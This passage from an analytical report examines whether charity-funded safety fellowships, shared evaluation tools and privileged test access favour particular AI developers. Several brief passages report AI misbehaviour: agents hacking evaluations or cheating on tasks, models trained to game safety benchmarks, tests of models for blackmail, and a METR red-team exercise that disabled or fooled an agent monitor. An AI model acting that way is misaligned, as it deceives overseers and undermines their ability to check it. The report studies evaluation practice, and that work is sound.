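| MATS | Mostly charities | Developers, non-profits, government | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
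| Astra | Constellation, which Coefficient Giving funds | Senior safety researchers | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | Anthropic | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | OpenAI | None yet (the pilot runs until February 2027) |

The outcomes are not comparable, because the first two count everyone who stayed in the field and the third counts hires by one company.

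More than 40% of Anthropic's first cohort of fellows joined the company. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the planned size of that cohort at 10 to 15, which would mean at least five to seven hires. Anthropic has now had more than 200 fellows, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work there full-time on safety. If that share held for all 200, about 70 people would have done so.

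When Anthropic pays to train its own recruits, that is an ordinary hiring expense, so a funder should leave it out of any estimate of what a grant did. In practice, company spending and grant spending are hard to separate, because the team at Constellation that runs Astra also supports the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, and OpenAI's fellows can work in Constellation's offices. The developers may well pay for this, but a charity that funds Constellation should ask to see how it splits the costs.

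### What surveys of alumni can show

In 2024, MATS surveyed the people who had completed its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment work (49% in a job or internship and 29% independently). One respondent (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities.

If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and the work of the 85 who did not reply is unknown. About 56 of the respondents (78%) did alignment work. The share among all alumni would be 36% (56 of 157) if none of the non-respondents did alignment work, and 90% (141 of 157) if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but a share well below 78% is plausible. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to do alignment work, the share would be 57%.

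An analyst could narrow the range in a few days by looking up the 85 people online. If they found 60, and 40 of those did alignment work, the share would be between 61% and 77%, whatever the other 25 were doing.

The survey is even less informative about capabilities work. Based on the replies alone, the share of alumni doing it could be anywhere from 1% to 55%. MATS later listed three alumni who had described their work as capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which strongly affects a model's capabilities (one described the job as "alignment and pretraining"). The third worked with safety start-ups. Two of the three had replied too late for the published statistics, which is a small hint that people who reply late or not at all differ from those who reply promptly.

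The 2025 survey had more replies (123) but probably a lower response rate, since MATS had by then trained several hundred people. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound. The results also can't be used to count hires by developers. MATS recorded 94% of the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier developer, so the two categories must overlap almost completely.

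Tracing people through public profiles avoids non-response. In a hand-built dataset of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, about 30 (4.5%) were at frontier developers outside the dedicated safety teams. This figure is rough because the compiler worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of safety work. Of the 647 people, 21.5% had done more than one fellowship, so two programmes can claim credit for the same career, and a funder who supports both may count it twice.

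In a more recent comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, someone from MATS wrote that alumni hold only eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. In the 2024 survey the ratio was 56 to 1, or 35 to 1 excluding independent researchers. Alumni may have changed teams since then, or the newer data may be more complete or define capabilities more broadly. MATS could settle this by publishing the breakdown by employer and team.

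### Which developers attract and keep researchers

A developer benefits from a recruit only while the recruit stays. The table combines two sets of figures on technical staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire calculated how many recent hires each company had kept (Fortune, 2025). The other two columns come from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's results.

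| Developer | Kept, of staff hired in the previous two years (2025) | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not available |

Arrivals per departure depends on how fast a company hires as well as how loyal its staff are. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year. If one hires 1,000 people and the other 200, their ratios are 10 and 2, although their staff are equally likely to leave. Much of Anthropic's ratio of 22 must come from its rapid growth. Anthropic's retention figure, which hiring doesn't inflate in this way, was barely above Google DeepMind's in 2025. DeepMind's position has probably worsened since, because its ratio was about 12 in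 2023 and it has lost several well-known scientists this year.

The direction of the moves is clearer. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

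These figures cover all technical staff, and safety researchers may behave differently. But they suggest two corrections to any count of placements. Anthropic also attracts researchers who never did a fellowship, so some of the fellows it hires would have gone there anyway. And a fellow whose first job is at DeepMind or OpenAI may later take that training to Anthropic, so counting only first jobs can understate how much Anthropic gains.

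### What a hire adds

The most obvious benefit to a developer is safety research. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that one person there had 18 people reporting to them. A team like that needs recruits who can soon work without much supervision and then manage others. Kidd thinks this is why employers complain that they can't find people while many retrained applicants can't find jobs.

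Safety research can affect competition when it helps a developer release a product. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic says this became a key part of the safeguards it uses for models that might help someone make dangerous weapons. The work was public, so other developers could use it, but Anthropic had supervised it and could hire the person who did it. Other fellows' work benefits developers more evenly. One group released free software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, and another tested 16 models from several developers for blackmail and similar behaviour.

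A respected researcher also makes it easier to recruit the next one, and the effect can work in reverse. Zeki's founder noted that DeepMind began to lose ground around when it tightened its publication rules. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and were suddenly asked to build products. But DeepMind's rivals were also offering very high pay and shares that might soon be very valuable, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

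Finally, a safety researcher may change teams and work on capabilities. This is almost impossible to see from outside, because someone who moves from alignment to pretraining at Anthropic keeps the same employer and often the same job title ("member of technical staff"). Anyone tracking only employers would still count the person as a success. Few cases are known, but one good pretraining researcher could improve a developer's competitive position more than several people in alignment. A move can be hard to classify even when only the name of the work changes. Kidd argues that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people are keener to build more powerful systems once they can control them. That goes too far for research on rare disasters, but it fits RLHF well.

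### Do charities subsidise the leading developer?

Some people in AI safety object that charities are paying to recruit for the companies that create the danger. The objection has considerable merit. Anthropic pays for its own fellowship, so it evidently values this kind of training and would probably fund more of it if MATS closed. To that extent, a grant to MATS saves Anthropic money and adds fewer safety researchers than the number of graduates suggests. But training is limited by mentors' time as well as money, and an Anthropic researcher who supervises a MATS fellow presumably has less time for one of Anthropic's own fellows.

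The usual reply is that some safety work needs a developer's models, though the need varies with the work. Kidd says researchers can do excellent interpretability work on open-weight models, which are now about as capable as the best models of a year or so ago. He thinks research on supervising models stronger than their supervisors benefits more from the newest ones. The reply is strongest for building safeguards into products, where engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS concluded from its interviews that nobody can study this outside a frontier developer, but it also found that developers mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. Fellows are more likely to get research jobs, for which the reply is weaker.

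Fellowships don't provide this access either. Anthropic has its fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, and OpenAI gives its fellows credits to use its models but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. A fellow who needs a developer's unreleased models has to take a job at that developer.

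Many fellows work outside the frontier developers. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists Redwood, the evaluator METR and the American and British government testing bodies among the employers of its first cohort, alongside the three frontier developers. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo's chief executive says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Staff at an organisation that tests several developers' models benefit those developers more evenly than staff at a single developer would.

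Another defence is that safety has far fewer researchers than capabilities, so each new one matters more. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the graduates went into capabilities. This defence concerns the overall balance of research and doesn't address the complaint about subsidies, because all 1,000 graduates could have gone to the same company.

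Averages can also hide a few very influential people. Critics point out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew partly out of earlier efforts to get talented people interested in AI risk. The Coefficient Giving post's author replies that those efforts also produced the people now working to reduce the risk, and that with so much money already in AI, new recruits will speed it up far less than the early ones did. I would give the second point more weight if the question were only how fast AI develops, but the point doesn't address which developer gets the recruits.

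### A placement register

An analyst can settle much of this by keeping a register of everyone a programme accepts or narrowly rejects. The entries below are invented.

| Person | Selection | First employer and team | Offers declined | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted | Developer A, alignment | Developer B | Developer A, pretraining |
| 2 | Accepted | Government institute, testing | Developer A | Government institute, testing |
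| 3 | Waiting list | Developer A, alignment | None | Developer A, alignment |

The team column shows moves like the first person's, which a list of employers would miss. Declined offers show which organisation lost the recruit. Developer B lost the first person to a direct rival, but if the declined offer had come from a university, no rival would have lost a recruit. The register contains personal data, so the programme should publish only totals and ask people for consent when they apply.

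The third person, who narrowly missed a place, is included for comparison. Kidd has written that many rejected applicants are very proficient, and that without MATS a typical fellow would have applied for a grant, moved to a research hub and hoped to find a mentor. Following people who narrowly missed a place shows what they actually do.

MATS has no cut-off score that would separate near misses from the rest. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that in the largest track in summer 2026, mentors ranked 30% of the applicants in the third-lowest tenth by score and 26% of those in the seventh-lowest. An analyst could match accepted and rejected people with similar scores, but the scores leave out a lot. In three earlier cohorts, application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. The 63 or so people on the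 waiting list are a better comparison group, because mentors had judged them good enough to rank.

Suppose the register gives these results for 120 accepted applicants and 63 on the waiting list:

| Employer after two years | Accepted | Waiting list | People moved by the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 30% | 20% | +12 |
| Developer B | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Developer C | 5% | 10% | −6 |
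| Evaluators, government and non-profits | 35% | 20% | +18 |
| Work outside AI safety | 20% | 40% | −24 |

Developer A hired 36 fellows, but only 12 of them because of the programme. The other 24, or 20% of all fellows, would have gone there anyway. Its rivals lost three people each on average, so Developer A gained 15 people relative to the average rival. To compare this gain with other channels, a funder would still have to convert it into money.

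Some people on the waiting list will get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. The analyst should keep people who get in later in the waiting-list group, because dropping them would leave only those who gave up or failed again, making the programme look better than it is. Keeping them somewhat understates the programme's effect, which is the safer error.

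One cohort is too small for a firm answer. With groups of 120 and 63 people, the margin of error on the 10-point difference for Developer A is about 13 points, so the true effect could be zero. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and if all three were this size, a year's data would cut the margin to about 7 points.

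## Tracing evaluation tools and access to tests

Some graduates of safety programmes go on to write evaluations. The people who write, pay for or run an evaluation can easily give one developer an advantage, sometimes without noticing. A funder might overlook this and expect a good evaluation to help all developers equally, because it can be used to test any company's model.

### How a test can favour one developer

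A developer that sees the questions early can train its model on them. Even if it promises not to, it can try several versions of the model on the questions and release whichever does best.

The software around a model also affects its test results. Testers usually run a language model inside a harness, a program that gives it instructions and tools. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model beat a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a test's harness resembles the software around one company's products, that company's models have an advantage because they are already suited to similar software. The resemblance can be accidental, for instance if the test's designers tried out their drafts on that company's model.

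Testing can also give a developer free engineering. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a researcher from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR relies on donors, who probably paid for at least part of a security test that Anthropic could have bought. Every developer can read the general lesson about monitoring an agent's reasoning, but only Anthropic learned where its own monitors were weak.

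Published test scores advertise a model, even when the test measures danger. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to help judge whether it could automate AI research. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. That result may alarm a safety researcher, but it may also give a company that needs software written a reason to use the model.

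### FrontierMath

The best-documented case of privileged access concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to measure AI progress. Epoch AI's paper about it, published on 7 November 2024, did not mention who had funded it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support at around the same time.

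Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this late. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post from January 2025, most of them had understood that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them, but it would see only the problems, not the solutions, for the 50 in the holdout set.

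| Material | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 problems | Problems and solutions | Problems and solutions | Nothing without OpenAI's written permission |
| 50 holdout problems | Problems only | Problems and solutions | Nothing without OpenAI's written permission |

Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but its contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before revealing who had paid. It asked before the launch in November and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with contributors, since the contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

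OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and Epoch AI reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI's account is plausible because little time passed between the creation of the problems and the o3 announcement. A promise not to train on the problems would still have allowed OpenAI to use them to choose between versions of a model, and the January post reported second-hand that OpenAI did so.

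Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The holdout set was not finished when OpenAI announced its result.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch AI used a different harness and a newer set of problems. OpenAI may also have let its model use much more computing power. The two scores mostly show that a headline number means little without a description of the setup.

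A better check would test one model on both the holdout problems and the other problems, using the same setup. Even that would catch only a large advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on a set of 50 and a set of 250.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, so it bought its access rather than receiving it as a gift from a charity. The arrangement still disadvantaged its rivals, who were compared on a test that one competitor owned. The public learned that OpenAI owned the test only when Epoch AI set out the terms after the January post.

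### What carries over to safety tests

FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, but the same questions about funding, ownership and disclosure apply to safety tests. A holdout set for a safety test, however, has to hide the questions as well as the answers. Hiding the solutions protects a mathematics test because they are hard to work out. In most safety tests, the developer already knows the right answer, such as refusing to help with a weapon or telling the user the truth, so it can train its model to pass after seeing only the questions.

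A high score on a mathematics test wins customers, but a developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous skills, because a high one may delay a release. A developer with early access to such a test could train its model to refuse those particular questions, making it look safer than it is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that outsiders already find it hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

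Private questions also leak when an evaluator uses them, because testing a model on its developer's servers requires sending the developer the questions. FrontierMath's contributors had thought it unlikely that companies would retrieve the problems from their logs. An evaluator who tests five developers in turn may have shown the questions to all five, and the last developer tested has had the least time to learn from them.

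### Who controls the open tools

Many evaluators use free, open-source software. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) is the September release of Inspect, a framework for running tests on language models. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, alter or sell it. The Institute offers over 200 ready-made evaluations with Inspect. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* is a recent release of the shared collection of tests, which a London non-profit now maintains.

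Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour. One AI model, the auditor, plays out a scenario with the model under test, and a second model, the judge, scores the conversation. Anthropic's Bloom tests a single behaviour in more depth. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at large scale, but keeps many of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

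| Tool | Origin | Licence | Maintainer now | Users include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | UK AI Security Institute, with Meridian Labs | Evaluators, and the makers of Petri, who built it on Inspect |
| Inspect Evals | UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact, Vector Institute | Open source | Generality Labs | Users of Inspect |
| Petri | Anthropic | Open source | Meridian Labs, with the UK AI Security Institute's red team | Anthropic, UK AI Security Institute |
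| Bloom | Anthropic | Open source | Meridian Labs | Anthropic, users of Petri |
| Hawk | METR | Open source | METR | METR, at least one government unit |
| METR's task suites | METR, partly with Epoch AI | Mixed, with many tasks private | METR | METR, on several developers' models |

Anthropic was in an odd position during Petri's first months because it had written the test, run it and published how its competitors did. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the first trials covered 14 leading models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and compared more recent frontier models. Later in 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, so that people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible".

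The handover changed who decides on future versions of Petri, but Anthropic still has what it learned from using the tool on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it first decided which behaviours Petri tests for. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now comes with over 170 scenarios, and Anthropic has had about a year to improve its models on many of them. A rival that adopts Petri today will probably look worse at first, even if its models are equally safe overall.

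The rival also saves a good deal of work by using Petri. When Anthropic released the tool, it explained that researchers without one often have to build test environments, run the models, read the transcripts and combine the results by hand. This shared benefit may well exceed Anthropic's head start.

### When developers buy the testers

Control of an evaluation tool can also pass from an independent company to an AI developer. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes widely used software for finding security flaws in AI products. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and promised to continue the open-source version (OpenAI, 2026).

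Promptfoo's users lose little at first if OpenAI keeps that promise, and if it doesn't, the open-source licence lets others continue from the existing code. But OpenAI can now decide which features appear first in Frontier and which models the free version supports best. A bank that compares OpenAI's models with Anthropic's may be using a tool that OpenAI owns.

The number of customers affected is unclear. OpenAI claimed that over 25% of Fortune 500 companies, or at least 125, trusted Promptfoo's tools. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* counted 30-plus, along with more than 125,000 developers. The two figures may differ over whether a company counts as a user when one employee tries the free version. An analyst should ask how many companies pay for the tools.

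Developers have also hired whole teams without buying the company. In 2025, OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, and Anthropic hired the team behind Humanloop. Both start-ups sold evaluation tools. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reportedly considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, but Goodfire turned it down. These companies mostly sold products to businesses, so the deals are weak evidence about non-profit evaluators. But they show that a tool's ownership can change within months, so an analyst should check who owns it before relying on an old assessment.

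### What evaluators need from developers

Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model unless the company allows it. Anthropic gave METR remote access to Mythos 5 and a small amount of further information. METR's tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR judged, partly from what Anthropic had told it, that the model probably couldn't automate projects lasting several weeks.

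Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because a model might do harm inside the company months before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from this, but METR's experience with Mythos 5 supports the argument.

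Developers began to accept this in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can redact certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what qualifies. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

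The terms of these arrangements affect who benefits. OpenAI supplies Apollo Research with the computing power for its tests and may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some lessons. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI pays the full cost, it has bought a service, but if a charity pays part of it, OpenAI gains something that rivals would have to buy.

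Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This independence is hard to achieve. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture is too big to need Anthropic's money, but it earns fees by helping businesses adopt AI and presumably wants good relations with the companies that make it.

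*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares Constellation's research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who lived with or dated the people they audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

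These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they don't show that its conclusions are wrong. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of an earlier Anthropic report because it expected the company to revise the report. But an evaluator might also soften its criticism to keep its access, and readers couldn't detect this from what it publishes.

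### METR's reviews in autumn 2026

METR's reports from 2026 show how access and publication can pull in opposite directions.

| METR's report | What METR saw | Developer's control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot risk report on four developers, February–March | Their most capable internal models and some non-public information | Redaction | No redactions important to the conclusions beyond those the report notes |
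| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Redaction | Most of the most informative evidence redacted |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

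The November criticism was more pointed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it described what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind its views.

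Anthropic's reason may well be sincere. Details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals catch up, which might increase the overall risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. To competitors, METR's conclusion resembles a warning in Ding's model, since it suggests that Anthropic may have made a breakthrough without revealing how. Customers and investors could interpret it the same way.

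Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that talk of audits is premature. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop one. This makes secrecy especially harmful now, although this argument is stronger for evidence about a model's behaviour than for details of how a company trains it.

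### The case for sharing tools

A good free tool can also narrow the gap between developers. Suppose building something like Inspect costs $2 million and adapting the free version costs $100,000. A frontier developer that has already built its own gains little or nothing. A small developer whose customers insist on testing saves $1.9 million. A start-up that would never have spent $2 million on tests gains only what the tests are worth to it, perhaps $200,000 in extra sales, minus the $100,000 it spends adapting the tool. Crediting every user with $1.9 million would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

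Shared tools also make results easier to compare. When every company writes its own tests, each can choose tests that suit its models, so buyers learn little from the scores. Solaiman made a similar complaint about inconsistent methods. OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) argues that working together on Inspect produced more comprehensive and reliable evaluations than developers would have built alone. It also says the work gave the UK institute influence over the standards others follow. The argument is sensible, though OpenUK promotes open technology and so has a reason to be enthusiastic.

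Shared tests make results comparable, but they may also spread one team's blind spots to everyone who uses them. Without a shared test, though, a small developer often does no testing at all. A shared tool under neutral control would probably help smaller developers more than the leaders, unless the tests require computing power that only the leaders can afford.

### Keeping an access log

An analyst can measure privileged access with a log of who could see which parts of a test, and from what date. Problems, solutions, scoring rules and the harness need separate entries, because access to one may not include the others. The log should also note who paid, who owns the material and who can block publication. It should record every run on a developer's servers, along with any promise to delete the questions afterwards.

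When each developer got access to a test matters more than which developers got it. A developer that sees a test in January has five months to practise if its rivals first see it in June. If all of them see it on the same day, the test may become less informative, but no developer gains an advantage over the others. An analyst can estimate the value of a head start from what a rival would have had to pay for a similar set of practice questions. For FrontierMath, that would be the cost of commissioning a few hundred hard problems with solutions, and the analyst should subtract what OpenAI paid from its gain.

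Evaluators could keep such a log with little effort, but it wouldn't record informal access. A researcher who moves from an evaluator to a developer may remember the questions, and people who share an office may discuss them.

### Counting contributors and users

Public code repositories show who works on a tool. An analyst can sort the accepted changes by each contributor's employer when the change was made, and separate major changes from spelling corrections. If one AI developer's staff wrote most of the tests or decide which changes to accept, the tool may come to suit that developer's models.

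Counts of outside contributions can mislead. Inspect Evals now accepts code only from contributors its maintainers have approved in advance, so a drop could reflect the new policy rather than a loss of interest. Many people also contribute from personal accounts that don't name an employer.

To find out who benefits from a tool, an analyst can count its dependents, the other software that needs it to run. Repositories often list these, and they are better evidence of use than stars, which users award with a click. One snapshot of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* showed 1,281 stars and 286 forks, or copies that someone made to work on, but neither figure shows how many developers rely on it. A frontier developer can run Inspect privately thousands of times a day without appearing in any public count, so the analyst should also search model reports and ask the companies.

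### Running the test again

The most direct check for a biased design is to have an independent group rerun the evaluation in a different setup. The group should test several developers' models, because a harder setup may lower everyone's score. In this invented example, Developer A designed the original harness:

| Model's developer | Score with A's harness | Score with independent harness | Change in points |
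|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 58% | −12 |
| B | 62% | 60% | −2 |
| C | 50% | 49% | −1 |

A's score falls by 12 points, while its rivals' scores fall by 1.5 points on average. The original harness therefore favoured A by about 10.5 points, enough to put it in first place. If all three scores had fallen by 12 points, the ranking would have stayed the same and there would be no sign that the harness favoured A.

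The independent harness could itself be unfair to A, so the group should try several, or give each developer the same time and money to adapt one. For a tool like Petri, the group should also try several judge models. If Claude, GPT and Gemini models each grade the same conversations and each rates its own developer's model highest, part of the ranking comes from the judge.

Evaluators should test each model several times in each setup, since scores vary from run to run. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because METR found that in some apparently successful runs on its longest tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. A harness that makes cheating easier could change the ranking without showing which model is better.

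Outsiders can't always repeat a test exactly. Solaiman noted that doing so may require a model's parameters, which most frontier developers keep secret. Companies also update and withdraw models, so outsiders have to start their test while the original version is still available.

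## Measuring what a reputation for safety earns and costs

Few customers rerun safety tests or even read the results. They rely on what they have heard about the developer, so a reputation for safety can win business whether or not the company's models are safer than its rivals'. It can also cost the company money, because people expect more of a developer known for safety and notice its failures.

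### Four audiences

Business customers worry that a model will leak their data or delete a database. Most can't judge an alignment paper, so they treat a record of publishing mainly as a sign that the developer is careful.

Recruits are better judges. Once they join, they can see how the company behaves, so it can't mislead them for long, and they can tell everyone else what they see. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation, according to The State of AI. He resigned in September, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quotes his warning that frontier developers are "gambling with our lives". He still thought the company's safety work was sincere, but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

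Investors mostly care about accidents. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expected a failure by an AI agent to lead to legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments or lost trust among businesses. Safety research reassures investors if they think it makes such failures rarer.

Governments buy AI and can restrict its sale. Officials may listen more to a developer with a strong research record, but the developer's published warnings also give them reasons to intervene.

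### When the signal is believable

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal separates good job applicants from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more. The same logic applies to developers. Suppose that opening a model to outside testers costs a careful developer $2 million and a careless one $20 million, because the testers find far more for the careless one to fix. If the resulting reputation is worth $10 million in sales, only the careful developer lets the testers in, and buyers can trust the signal. If it is worth $25 million, both do, and buyers can't tell them apart, although the careless developer has at least had to fix its faults.

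A research paper is a weaker signal of safety because it costs a rich company about the same whether or not the company uses the result. The paper is more convincing if outsiders can check that the method is used in the product and works there. Turning down a profitable contract costs any company money, but it signals safety only if a careless company would have accepted the contract.

When a charity funds a paper, every developer may gain the method, but most of the credibility may go to the developer whose staff co-wrote it.

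### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. US companies that do this must describe their business and the main risks to investors, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers how safety could help or hurt its sales.

Anthropic suggests that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses, but it says more about the drawbacks. A safety incident could hurt it more than it would hurt other developers, and delaying a model as a precaution could let rivals get ahead. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes related passages on how any safety controversy could do significant damage "regardless of fault or frequency", and how the rules Anthropic supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. Regulators "have and could continue to" use its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely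 than "less transparent competitors".

Lawyers write these risk factors to limit liability. If a company warns of a problem that later happens, investors will find it harder to sue for being misled. The safest approach is therefore to list every risk, however unlikely, and quantify very few of them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Readers can tell from the filing's length how thorough the lawyers were, but they can't tell how likely or costly any of the risks is.

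Most of the warnings describe what "could" happen, but the one about disclosures says that regulators "have" already used them. That warning is better evidence than the others because it states a fact under legal liability, although it doesn't name a case or a cost.

Other companies warn investors about similar risks. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its annual report for 2018 that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems that would harm its brands, and Microsoft gave a similar warning that year. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that government policy is also a standard subject of such warnings. The closest comparison would be a prospectus from OpenAI. Semafor reported in September that law firms were already working on the company's listing.

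Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) thinks the filing understates how willing Anthropic is to pay for safety, because the company wants to look normal to investors. If he is right, the filing is a poor guide to both the company's future behavior and the size of its risks.

### The Pentagon's designation

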